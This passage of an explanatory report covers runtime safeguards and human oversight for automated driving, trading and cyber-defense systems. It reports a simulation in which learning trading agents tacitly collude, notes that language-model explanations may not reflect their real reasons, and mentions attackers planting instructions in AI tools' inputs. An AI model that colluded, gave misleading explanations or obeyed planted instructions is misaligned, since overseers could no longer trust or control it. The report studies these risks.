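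RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports from a demonstration that the car chooses the safer and more comfortable of the two paths, usually the AI's. If so, the design is less strict than Simplex, in which comfort is never a reason not to switch to the verified controller. An overseer would want to know how the car chooses and how often it takes the conventional path.

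NVIDIA now also sells the approach for cars without a driver, with what it calls "independent safety safeguards" and monitoring while the car drives.

NVIDIA aims this version mainly at robotaxis. Volvo, Volkswagen's van division and others are building on the company's hardware, but Potter reports in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that none of these European projects was running as a full commercial service in October 2026. Evidence from ordinary traffic will therefore take time to gather.

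### A safe stop prepared in advance

A driverless car also needs a plan for when it cannot safely continue. A minimal-risk maneuver brings it to a stop in a place where a crash is unlikely, such as the shoulder of a freeway. The car can prepare the maneuver continuously:

1. It keeps a stored path to a safe stop that it has already checked.
2. When the learned driver proposes a movement, the car checks whether it could still reach a safe stop afterward.
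3. If it could, it makes the movement and stores the new stopping path.
4. If it could not, or if the check is late, it follows the old stopping path.

A missed deadline then leads to a stop that the car has already checked. The program that suggests stopping paths doesn't have to be reliable. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that checks during operation can replace verifying the fallback controller in advance. In one of their case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

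A fallback path can end safely without stopping the vehicle. Hobbs and colleagues note that an airplane can circle in a clear area and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. In each case, the stored path is safe only while its assumptions about everyone else hold. If another vehicle pulls onto the shoulder after the check, for example, the path to the shoulder is no longer safe.

### Correct rules with wrong information

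A rule that has been proved correct can still fail if its inputs are wrong. In the RSS example, if the front car is traveling at 15 meters per second but the rear car measures that speed as 20, the rear car will keep a distance of 32 meters when it needs 43. In the Tempe crash, a perfect braking rule would have helped only if the software had treated the pedestrian as something to brake for.

A fallback that acts on bad data can also cause the accident it is meant to prevent. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a faulty navigation unit could make Auto GCAS roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks its inputs and does not act if a part it depends on has failed.

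Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that engineers can test sensing separately, on recorded drives, and can use two independent systems to detect each object. If each system missed a hazard in one hour out of 30,000, and the misses were unrelated, both would miss in the same hour once in 900 million hours. Testing each system would take around 100,000 hours of recordings, which is feasible.

The weak point is the assumption that failures are unrelated. Low sun or heavy spray can blind several sensors at once. Kani describes redundancy in the CLA's sensing, planning and execution, but RoboHorizon reports that both driving systems run on a single chip, so one fault might disable both. *S3A* puts the verified controller and the switching logic on separate hardware, partly so that malware in the main controller cannot reach them.

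### When stopping is the dangerous choice

Hard braking on a clear freeway can cause a rear-end crash. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, by Topan, Anand and colleagues, gives an illustrative safety target of at most one false emergency braking at high speed per 10,000 hours. At that rate, 3,000 cars each driving 10 hours a day would brake for nothing about three times a day. Showing with 95% confidence that a car meets the target would take about 30,000 hours of driving without one such error.

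How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how much harm an unnecessary intervention does. An elevator door can reopen whenever something might be in the way, because the passengers lose only a few seconds. Auto GCAS, by contrast, must not activate while the aircraft is landing or refueling in the air. Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third.

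Engineers can prepare different fallbacks for different situations. A car in a tunnel might slow down and drive on to the exit, and brake to a stop only if it can no longer steer. One common rule is to wait until only one safe maneuver is left and start it just before it becomes impossible. This keeps unnecessary interventions rare, but leaves little room for error in predicting when that point will come.

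### Harms that no rule names

The Waymo car in Austin could have kept every gap the RSS formula requires while illegally passing the school bus. Engineers should add a rule about school buses after such an incident, but they can add rules only for harms they have thought of or seen. Limits fixed in advance work best when the worst outcomes are few and easy to measure, as collisions are. They help much less with a system that can do harm in many unrelated ways.

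Adding rules also creates conflicts between them. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and also about to leave its permitted airspace. One design handles the most urgent danger first, so the aircraft may climb out of that airspace. A design that handles both dangers together may find a maneuver that breaks neither limit, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

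### Limits so tight that the AI adds nothing

The safest assumption about the car ahead is that it could stop instantly. In the RSS example, this raises the minimum gap from 32 to 57 meters, even with a 0.2-second response. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that such caution would prevent normal traffic, and want regulators to set reasonable values. A regulator that assumes gentler braking allows smoother traffic but accepts some crashes when a driver brakes harder than assumed. People can at least debate that choice openly in advance, which is harder when the trade-off is inside a neural network.

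If a fallback takes over too often, its users may abandon it. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch Auto GCAS off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided that Auto GCAS should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before it would be too late to pull up, by which time an alert pilot would already have reacted.

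A carmaker could similarly record how often the fallback takes over and for how long. If the fallback drives for most of a trip, the learned driver contributes little, and the company will be tempted to loosen the limits. Regulators would want to see those figures before agreeing to looser limits.

### Envelopes that change with the situation

A fixed envelope has to be safe in the worst conditions it covers. A car traveling at 30 meters per second needs 64 meters to stop if it brakes at 7 meters per second squared, but 113 meters if a wet road reduces its braking to 4. A car that always assumed a wet road would be far too cautious on dry days, so researchers are looking for envelopes that adapt to current conditions.

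In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), a car's software repeatedly calculates everywhere the car could be within a short time. It switches to a safety controller if that area overlaps an obstacle or the area another vehicle could reach. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), engineers do the hard analysis during design, and the system uses it while running to construct a safe region for current conditions. *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Non-Control-Affine Systems* (2026) bases a barrier function on the path the system is predicted to follow under a fallback controller. That path must stay safe for a set period and end in a region where the fallback can keep the system safe.

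These methods give the learned controller more room, but they also depend on more information. A car that misclassifies ice as dry road will calculate an envelope that is much too wide. Adaptive envelopes are also harder to review in advance, because a regulator can approve only the method that produces the limits, not the limits themselves as with a fixed envelope. To investigate a crash, the regulator will therefore need a record of the limits the car was using at the time.

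## Trading: order limits, kill switches and testing

Regulators require high-speed trading firms to limit the orders their software can send to an exchange, test the software beforehand, monitor it while it trades and be able to stop it. Nobody expects the firms to give a reason for each trade. Official investigations of two expensive failures show where these controls work and where they don't.

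### From a price change to an order

Suppose a firm keeps a server in the same building as an exchange, and a share is trading at $40. An order might come about like this:

1. The exchange publishes a new price, and the server receives it.
2. A small neural network combines it with recent prices and outputs a single number, such as a forecast of the price one second from now.
3. If the forecast is high enough, a fixed rule turns it into an order to buy 500 shares at no more than $40.01 each.
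4. A separate program compares the order with limits that the firm set beforehand.
5. If the order is within the limits, the program passes it to the exchange. Otherwise the program blocks it.

The network is often an LSTM (long short-term memory), which processes a series of data step by step and carries a running summary forward. Firms that need the shortest delays may run it on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure for one task. Fowler, Chalmers and colleagues at Myrtle.ai, which sells software for these chips, explain the advantage in *Low Latency Financial LSTM Inference for STAC-ML™ Markets (Inference) Benchmark*. Ordinary processors lose time coordinating their many parts on such a small job, while an FPGA coordinates its parts easily and keeps the most heavily used weights in memory on the chip.

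STAC, a company that audits the speed of trading technology, tested a Myrtle.ai system in 2026 on three LSTMs of different sizes. The table compares the results with those in NVIDIA's *Achieving Single-Digit Microsecond Latency Inference for Capital Markets*, which come from an audited system with a more general-purpose chip. In 99% of runs, each system took no longer than the time shown. The numbers of weights are the file sizes that Fowler and colleagues list, divided by four bytes per weight.

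| Network | Weights | FPGA system | NVIDIA system |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM_A | 160,000 | under 2 microseconds | 4.7 microseconds |
| LSTM_B | 1 million | under 3 microseconds | 7.1 microseconds |
| LSTM_C | 30 million | under 8 microseconds | 15.8 microseconds |

These networks are tiny. Even Alpamayo 2 Edge, the small driving model, has 67 times as many weights as the largest of them.

The times cover only part of the second step. NVIDIA explains that the fastest systems do as much of the calculation as they can before the new price arrives, and that the benchmark doesn't count this preparation. Applying the fixed rule, checking the order against the limits and sending it to the exchange all add to the firm's real reaction time.

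The program that checks the order, like the switching logic in the Simplex architecture, doesn't depend on how the network works, because an order for 500,000 shares is too large for this firm whatever the forecast was.

### Limits on what can leave the firm

In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026) published a briefing to help national supervisors consistently apply RTS 6, the EU's detailed rules for firms that trade by algorithm. The briefing isn't binding, but firms can use it to see what supervisors will look for.

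ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) lists five kinds of limit that a firm should normally set for every financial instrument it trades by algorithm. With invented figures for the $40 share, they might be:

- a price collar, which rejects orders too far from the market price, such as an offer to buy at more than $40.80;
- a maximum order value of $100,000;
- a maximum order volume of 5,000 shares;
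- a message limit, which caps the number of orders, changes and cancellations at 1,000 a second;
- an execution throttle, which switches a strategy off after it has run a set number of times, until a member of staff turns it back on.

The volume limit is needed because the value limit relies on a price, which can be wrong. At $40 a share, the value limit alone stops any order for more than 2,500 shares. But if a faulty data feed reported 40 cents, an order for 100,000 shares would seem to be worth only $40,000 and would pass the value limit, while the volume limit would still block it.

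Firms often split a large "parent" order into many small "child" orders to avoid moving the price. A limit on each child order is not enough, because a program stuck in a loop could send thousands of small orders that are each within the limit. ESMA expects firms to check the parent order, each child order and the running total of the child orders.

When an order exceeds a limit, a hard block stops it, and a trader must not be able to override the block alone. Changing the limit requires a review involving the firm's risk and compliance staff. A soft block warns the trader at a lower threshold but lets the trader go ahead. Firms must have hard blocks, while ESMA only recommends soft ones.

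The main US rule is less specific. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) introduced Rule 15c3-5 in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give their customers direct access to one. A broker must have controls reasonably designed to block orders with the wrong price or size, apparent duplicates, and orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital limit. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply.

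### Stopping, watching and recording

RTS 6 requires firms to have a kill switch, which immediately cancels their open orders on one exchange or on all of them. It cannot reverse completed trades, and using it can cost money. For example, a firm that has just bought shares and is waiting to sell matching futures would be left exposed to a fall in the price. Staff who know this may hesitate, so a firm should decide beforehand what would justify using the switch and which limits should trigger it automatically.

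RTS 6 also requires real-time monitoring by both the trader in charge of the algorithm and risk staff independent of that trader. ESMA does not count the head of the trading desk as independent, and it doubts that an IT department has the authority to challenge a trader. An alert may lead staff to pause one algorithm in one share or to withdraw the firm from the market.

The monitoring system may take up to five seconds to produce an alert. In that time, a network that needs 2 microseconds per run could run 2.5 million times. Monitoring can therefore catch a bad pattern, such as a position that keeps growing, but only an automatic block can stop a single bad order.

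Later review depends on records. EU law requires high-frequency firms to keep time-stamped records of all their orders, including cancelled ones. The clock rules that took effect in 2018 allowed each firm's clock to be off by up to 100 microseconds. If one firm's clock ran 100 microseconds fast and another's 100 microseconds slow, their records could reverse the order of two events that were almost 200 microseconds apart. Such records reliably show what each firm did, but may not show which of two very fast firms acted first.

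The records also don't contain a reason for each order. But if the firm has kept the exact version of the network and its inputs, it can rerun the network and change one input at a time to see which changes would have prevented the order. Nobody could do this before the trade, but it gives investigators more information than a list of orders.

### Testing software that keeps changing

Firms must test an algorithm before they use it and again after any material change, meaning one that could alter its behavior or risk. ESMA lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes after which a firm should consider testing again. A firm that retrains its network every night would have to automate much of that testing.

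Small changes can also add up. Suppose each night's adjustment makes a network's average order 1% larger. A comparison with the previous day's version would show nothing alarming, but after 70 nights the orders would be twice as large (1.01⁷⁰ ≈ 2). ESMA warns firms to manage this risk. One way is to compare each new version with the last one the firm fully tested.

Neither RTS 6 nor the EU law behind it specifically addresses AI, so ESMA's passages on AI build on duties that firms already have. Each firm must assess its compliance with RTS 6 every year, and supervisors should check whether the assessment considers the firm's use of AI. Firms should also consider the risks of trading signals from advanced AI when they set their limits, even if conventional software places the orders. Because compliance staff must have a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work, ESMA concludes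 that the algorithms should be explainable and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions.

Firms can prepare such an explanation over weeks, and it does not have to accompany each order. It is less certain how much the explanation would reveal. A firm can describe what data it used to train a network with 30 million weights and what it trained the network to predict, and still not know what the network will do in a market crash. Tests on simulated crashes are probably better evidence of how the network will behave than any description.

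The UK kept its own version of RTS 6 after leaving the EU. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate limits on orders, and many ran the checks on an internal server that blocked any order that broke a limit. Firms also introduced new algorithms cautiously, some with small pilot trades that staff examined closely.

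Other practices varied more between firms. Some firms tested their algorithms on the most turbulent periods in recent history and updated the data after each new shock, while others considered only a narrow range of conditions. Firms that bought algorithms from outside relied on the seller's simulations. Some had outdated policies, or had never written down what counted as a material change. At some firms, compliance staff knew too little about the technology to challenge the traders effectively.

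The FCA based these findings on firms' self-assessments, supporting documents, data and meetings, which are weaker evidence than live tests of the limits. It asked two firms to attest that they would make progress and had made no further data requests since the review, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom-of-information request. Order limits seem to be the part of the system that firms do best. They are also the easiest part to get right, because a limit either blocks an order or doesn't, whereas someone has to judge whether a test was demanding enough.

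### Knight Capital: limits that could not stop anything

On August 1, 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, cost the company more than $460 million. The fault was in conventional software, but a neural network connected to the same controls could have done similar damage. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs how it happened:

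1. Knight was updating the program that split its customers' orders into child orders. A technician installed the new code on seven servers but missed the eighth, which still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003.
2. The new code reused a setting that had once switched the old function on. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server, it ran the old function.
3. The old function should have stopped once it had filled the customer's order. But Knight had moved the part that counted the shares in 2005 and had not tested the function again, so the server went on sending child orders.

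Knight made 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted trades, but nothing connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. The unwanted positions totaled $6.65 billion. If they grew steadily, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic cutoff at $2 million would have stopped the server in less than a second.

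Knight relied on people instead. Senior staff saw the positions building up soon after the market opened, but their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no written instructions for when to disconnect a faulty system. While the server kept trading, the technology team tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run the old function too. If the positions grew at a steady rate, disconnecting the system after one minute would have left Knight with about $150 million of them.

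Starting at 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function by name and could have warned them. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Rule 15c3-5 already applied to Knight, but a rule achieves little if a firm misunderstands its own systems. Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that they complied, without considering what would happen if this program malfunctioned. Ten months before the failure, staff had mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not check whether other systems could send erroneous orders. It later paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

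A simple program that compared the number of shares in outgoing orders with the number customers had ordered would have caught the fault, without any information about why the server was sending orders.

### Citigroup: 711 warnings and an OK button

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes a trader's error at Citigroup's London broker on May 2, 2022. The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. The system prepared to sell 58 million units of a stock index, worth $444 billion. The table shows what happened to that basket of shares.

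| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| The trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| The trader entered | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped | $248 billion |
| The execution system did not accept | $7 billion |
| The execution system began selling, then suspended | $163 billion |
| The bank sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

The trader first saw a window with 711 warnings, only the top 18 of them visible without scrolling, and dismissed every warning the system let traders dismiss. A soft block on the basket's total value should have displayed that total, but could not calculate it because a data feed was down. The figure the trader checked was also wrong because of the outage, and happened to read 58 million.

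Poor design was only part of the problem. A final window showed the correct value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, but the trader still clicked OK. A clearer list of warnings might not have helped someone who was already sure the order was right.

A hard block on the whole basket would have stopped the order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident, but the London desk had none. London's hard limit of $2 billion applied to each stock separately, so it allowed a sale of one company's shares worth 34 times as much as the entire basket the trader meant to sell.

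Monitoring failed too. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the mistake. That desk passed on none of the 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A second team's system filtered out all but eight of them, and the team sent its first email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the sale.

Citigroup sold 24 times what the trader had intended and lost $48 million, although one could count the controls as a success because the bank sold only 0.3% of the basket by value. Slow execution also helped limit the sale. The trader needed 11 minutes to notice that something was wrong and another three to cancel, which would have been too late if the bank's algorithm had sold everything at once instead of spreading the sale over the whole day.

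Another control suspended sales of a stock if its price had moved too far since the order arrived, but the threshold had become too loose. Citigroup had raised it from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually volatile, to avoid constant interruptions. That was a reasonable response to false alarms, but the bank then did not review the threshold for two years. ESMA now expects firms to count how often their limits trigger and to use those counts when they revise the limits.

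The FCA fined the broker £27.8 million. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) added £33.9 million, partly for breaches of rules on algorithmic trading. (The PRA, or Prudential Regulation Authority, supervises banks in the UK.)

### What one firm's limits cannot catch

While Citigroup was selling, an index of shares in continental Europe fell by just over 4% in five minutes. The bank sold about $100 million a minute on average. If 50 firms had networks that had learned from similar data and all forecast a fall, each might sell $20 million a minute. Each firm could be within its own limits, but together they would be selling ten times as fast as Citigroup did.

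Limits can even make such a fall worse. If many firms' software stops trading once prices have dropped by 5%, the buyers among them leave at once. Something similar happened in the US "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. The SEC and the US futures regulator described in their joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), how one large automated sale of futures started a rapid decline, and how many automated systems then paused or withdrew. Futures prices began to recover after the exchange stopped trading for five seconds. An exchange can impose such a pause without knowing why anyone is selling, and it sees orders from every firm.

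It isn't clear that AI makes traders more likely to move together. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee of the US Federal Reserve repeated classic herding experiments with language models in place of people. The models relied more on their own information than people did and were less likely to follow other traders. Firms also have a reason to build different models, because a forecast that everyone shares earns little. But neural networks trained on the same price history may reach the same forecast and sell together without copying each other, and the experiments don't rule this out.

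Collusion is harder to spot because prices need not move suddenly. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated a market in which several trading programs, each with private information about an asset's value, learned by trial and error. A program that trades aggressively earns more at first, but the price soon reflects its private information and everyone's profits shrink. The programs learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than competing traders should, although they never communicated and nobody had told them to cooperate.

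The programs reached this outcome in two ways. In some conditions, they learned to respond to signs of aggressive trading by trading aggressively themselves, which made it unprofitable to be the first to trade aggressively. In others, they learned badly. Aggressive trades sometimes lost money by chance, and a program that had such losses stopped trying these trades before it could learn that they were profitable on average. If all the programs share this bias, they all become too cautious, and the result looks the same from outside as in the first case.

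The main objection is that real markets are much less orderly than the simulation. The simulated programs had a very long time to learn against the same rivals under the same rules. In a real market, conditions change, new firms enter and people replace strategies that stop working, and any of these could break up a tacit arrangement. The simulation shows that learning programs can reach such an arrangement without being instructed to, but not how often trading firms' algorithms do.

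None of the five order limits would detect it, because each program sends fewer and smaller orders than it otherwise would. A firm that tested only its own algorithm would probably find nothing wrong either. The FCA found that some firms considered market misconduct mainly when reviewing completed trades and gave it less attention in testing. A regulator could look for the pattern in the combined records of many firms, or run several firms' algorithms against each other in a simulated market. For the simulation, firms would have to hand over their most valuable secrets, and the regulator would have to repeat it whenever a firm retrained its algorithm.

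## Cyber defense: responses authorized in advance

A trading firm's order limits mainly protect it from its own software. A company defending a computer network also faces attackers who choose when to strike, often at night or on a holiday. Its security team can authorize software in advance to disconnect an infected laptop at three in the morning without waking anyone for approval. The team then has to decide how certain an infection must be before the software acts, which machines it may disconnect, and how people can undo its mistakes.

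### Three speeds of defense

Only part of cyber defense is too fast for visible reasoning. The table again assumes 10 milliseconds per token, and the time range for containing an intruder comes from the industry figures in the next subsection.

| Task | Example | Time available | Tokens that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Rejecting a malicious request to a website | About 10 milliseconds | 1 |
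| Containing | Cutting an infected laptop off the network | 27 seconds to 29 minutes | 2,700 to 174,000 |
| Investigating and repairing | Finding out how an intruder got in, installing a fix | Hours to weeks | 360,000 or more |

People have to reason beforehand about what to block. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, deployed rules against two flaws in the programming language PHP before the public learned the details (Cloudflare, 2026). The rules examine both the incoming request and the server's response, so they can stop an attack or keep exposed data from reaching the attacker.

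Defenders usually have time for written reasoning when containing an intruder. Suppose software needs 15 seconds to detect an infected laptop and 5 seconds to disconnect it. If the intruder needs 27 seconds to reach a second machine, 7 seconds remain, enough for 700 tokens shared between a model's explanation and a monitor's check. If the intruder needs 29 minutes, there is time for a long analysis, a second opinion and review by a person already at the screen. The deadline does not force a company to skip the reasoning in that case, so a company that skips it is saving money or effort.

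### How fast intruders spread

Breakout time is the time between an intruder's first access to a network and their move to another machine. The US security company CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal groups at 29 minutes in 2025 and the fastest case at 27 seconds. The company describes the average as 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year.

Other companies publish similar-sounding figures that measure different things. Palo Alto Networks examined more than 750 major incidents and found that the fastest quarter of intruders began taking data out within 72 minutes, down from 285 minutes a year earlier, according to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026*.

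Some criminals specialize in breaking into networks and then hand their access to another group, which may steal data or encrypt files for ransom. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026*, which presents data from Google's incident-response business, Mandiant, reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, partly because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in. But the 22 seconds is not a breakout time, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that such hand-offs appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations.

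All three companies sell protection against fast attacks, so they have an interest in making them sound urgent. Their data also come from their own customers and investigations, which probably include more serious incidents than a random sample would. The trend toward speed is still believable, since the three measured different things and all found large drops. But speed is only part of the problem, because automatic containment does nothing about an intruder whom nobody has detected. Mandiant found that the median intruder stayed in a network for 14 days, up from 11, largely because of long-term espionage and North Korean IT workers.

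### How a preauthorized response works

Take an office laptop that starts encrypting files on a shared drive at three in the morning. A preauthorized response might run like this:

1. Software detects the encryption, along with attempts from the same laptop to log in to dozens of other machines.
2. A model combines these signals and estimates a 97% probability of an attack. The company's threshold for this response is 90%.
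3. The software looks up the machine on a list of the company's equipment and finds it in the group "office laptops", which it may isolate without asking.
4. It takes the permitted action, blocking all the laptop's connections except the one to the security service.
5. It immediately sends the evidence to the person on call, who can release the laptop.
6. The isolation has a limit of four hours. When the time is up, the software scans the laptop again and reconnects it if the scan finds nothing. Otherwise it extends the isolation and calls the person again.

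The new scan matters because an intruder who knows about the time limit could simply wait for it to pass.

A single threshold for every machine would be a mistake. Let p be the probability that the machine is infected, H the harm that isolating it would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the disruption. Isolation pays when p × H is greater than C, that is, when

p > C / H

As an invented example, suppose isolating an employee's laptop costs $500 in lost work and prevents $10,000 of damage if the laptop is infected. The software should then isolate the laptop whenever the chance of infection is above 5% (500 / 10,000), even if the laptop is probably clean, because a mistaken isolation costs only $500.

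Now suppose the suspicious machine is a hospital server that holds medication records. Disconnecting it forces staff to work on paper and postpone operations, which costs $400,000. If the server is infected, disconnecting it prevents $500,000 of damage, so the threshold for disconnecting rises to an 80% probability of infection.

Making an action easier to reverse lowers C, and so lowers the threshold. If the person on call can release the laptop within ten minutes, a mistake might cost $50, and the threshold falls to 0.5%. Reconnecting the server quickly would lower its threshold too, but a nurse may have given the wrong dose while it was offline, and nobody can reverse that. A hospital could reasonably decide that no probability is high enough for software to disconnect this server without a person's approval.

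It could still authorize a narrower response. Blocking one suspicious account's access to the server might cost $20,000 and prevent $400,000 of damage, which brings the threshold back to 5%. Security products are starting to offer narrower responses. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* describes how Microsoft has added containment that depends on a machine's role, so that administrators can protect critical systems without cutting them off completely.

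The formula works only if the probabilities are right. If only half the machines that a model rates 80% likely to be infected actually are, the hospital will disconnect its server too often. A security team can check the model's accuracy by comparing past ratings with what investigators later found, though it may have few past cases involving critical servers.

### What runs without approval today

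Microsoft documents one widely sold system in detail. The "automatic attack disruption" in its Defender products can take these actions, among others, without waiting for a person:

| Action | What it does |
|---|---|
| Contain a device | Blocks communication with a suspicious device |
| Isolate a device (in preview) | Blocks most of a device's traffic for a limited time but keeps its link to security services |
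| Contain a user | Temporarily stops a suspicious account from reaching protected devices |
| Disable a user | Suspends the account itself |

The decisions come from a mixture of decision trees, neural networks, small language models and other methods. Microsoft requires at least 99% confidence for containment, which means that at least 99% of these actions should respond to a real attack. It tests new detectors in an audit mode, then deploys them gradually.

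Even at 99%, up to 100 of every 10,000 containments could hit a harmless machine or account. The average doesn't show which machines or accounts are wrongly contained, and containing a hundred servers by mistake matters much more than containing a hundred laptops. It also doesn't measure how many attacks the detectors miss, and a stricter threshold normally means missing more.

For the laptop in the example, 99% is far stricter than the 5% the formula gives. A software company may still prefer 99% because customers who lose work to false alarms might turn the whole system off, as pilots said they would with the automatic pull-up in fighter jets.

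Customers can choose how much to automate for each group of devices. With the "full" setting, which Microsoft recommends, the software also removes threats automatically. The "semi" setting requires approval for some of those repairs, but Microsoft notes that attack disruption still runs without approval. A hospital that chose "semi" could therefore have its servers contained without anyone's consent. To prevent automatic containment, it would have to set the group to "no automated response", which Microsoft advises only for a limited number of devices.

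Software that enforces a different company policy can undo a response. Microsoft gives the example of a program that regularly checks that every current employee has an active account. If Defender suspends an account that an intruder has taken over, that program may reactivate it during the attack.

Staff can reverse all the automatic actions. Defender marks affected incidents with a tag and a yellow banner, lists each action in a central log, and shows on a diagram which accounts and devices it has restricted. An analyst can select a device on the diagram and release it, according to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*. The analyst can judge the decision from the recorded signals, without a written explanation from the model that made it.

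### Defenders that learn their own responses

Researchers are also building agents that choose among responses themselves. *COHORT* (2026) sorts automated defenders into four types, which differ in how much an overseer can read:

- Scripted agents carry out fixed steps and do no reasoning while they run, so people can review everything in advance.
- Planning agents work out their steps from a model of the network, and people can inspect both the model and the plan.
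- Reinforcement-learning agents are opaque and hard to move from one network to another.
- Language-model agents use general knowledge to propose, criticize and explain actions in words.

CAGE Challenge 2, a public competition from 2022, shows how scoring sets a reinforcement-learning defender's priorities. The agent protects a small simulated network. Each turn, it loses 0.1 points for every ordinary user's computer that an intruder fully controls and 1 point for every company server. If the intruder disrupts the most important server, the agent loses 10 points a turn. The agent can restore any machine to a clean state, but it loses 1 point each time because restoring a machine interrupts people's work.

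If we ignore the chance that the intruder spreads, restoring a user's computer improves the score only if the intruder would otherwise have kept it for more than 10 turns. For a company server, the threshold is one turn. The agent learns to act on these trade-offs without writing them down, but people can read them in the scoring rules and see what is wrong with them. The game gives every restoration the same penalty, so an agent trained on it has no incentive to be more cautious about restoring a hospital server than a laptop.

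A high score in a game like this is weak evidence that an agent would do well on a real network. *COHORT* notes that defense agents otherwise mostly work in abstract simulators or follow reactive playbooks. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Buhaiu, Loxdal and colleagues, 2026) reports a more realistic test on a cyber range, a network that the Swedish Defence Research Agency maintains for exercises and experiments.

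*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) instead uses a language model agent for the whole task. Such an agent can explain why it proposes disconnecting a machine, but as with the driving models, the explanation may not be the real reason. Another danger in security is that the agent may read text the intruder has written, for example in an email or a file name. According to CrowdStrike, attackers inserted malicious instructions into AI tools at more than 90 organizations in 2025.

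A company could still get much of the benefit by having the language model investigate and recommend, while conventional software allows only responses on the preauthorized list. It could also run the agent in audit mode for several months and compare its recommendations with what staff did.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

Security software can do more damage than an intruder if a mistake reaches every machine at once. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. These were less than 1% of Windows machines, but some belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks, and airlines canceled thousands of flights.

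The update contained new detection rules, which CrowdStrike sent out quickly to protect customers against new attack methods. One rule needed 21 input values, but Falcon supplied only 20. The mismatch had gone unnoticed because earlier rules accepted anything in the last position, so Falcon had never tried to read the missing value. The program that checked new rules was written as if all 21 values would be there, and it approved the file. CrowdStrike relied on that check and on the success of earlier releases, and did not first try the new rules on a small group of customers' machines. When Falcon tried to read the 21st value, it read memory it should not have accessed. Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error crashed the whole computer.

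CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which stopped further damage but did not repair most of the computers that had already crashed. They could not stay running long enough to download the correction, so staff had to restart many of them by hand in a special mode and delete the faulty file. An automatic reversal is of little use if it depends on a machine that the original action has disabled. Microsoft's device isolation avoids this problem by keeping the isolated device connected to Microsoft's security services.

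Before the outage, CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon itself in stages and let customers delay them, but it sent detection rules to everyone at once. Afterward, it began releasing the rules in stages too and gave customers more control over when to receive them. It also corrected the checking program and made Falcon confirm that a value exists before reading it.

If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of the affected machines and waited half an hour, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But staged release also delays sound updates, leaving the other 99% of machines without the new protection for half an hour, about as long as the average criminal intruder now takes to reach a second machine. For most updates the delay is worth it, because in that half hour a new rule helps only the few customers who face the attack it targets, while a faulty one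 can affect every customer.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP runs on the servers behind most websites. On the evening of October 20, 2026, its maintainers warned of two critical flaws, soon nicknamed PHP2Shell, and released a fix the next day. The flaws let an attacker run programs on a server without logging in. Many experts feared that attackers would use AI to work out how to exploit them within an hour of the fix's release.

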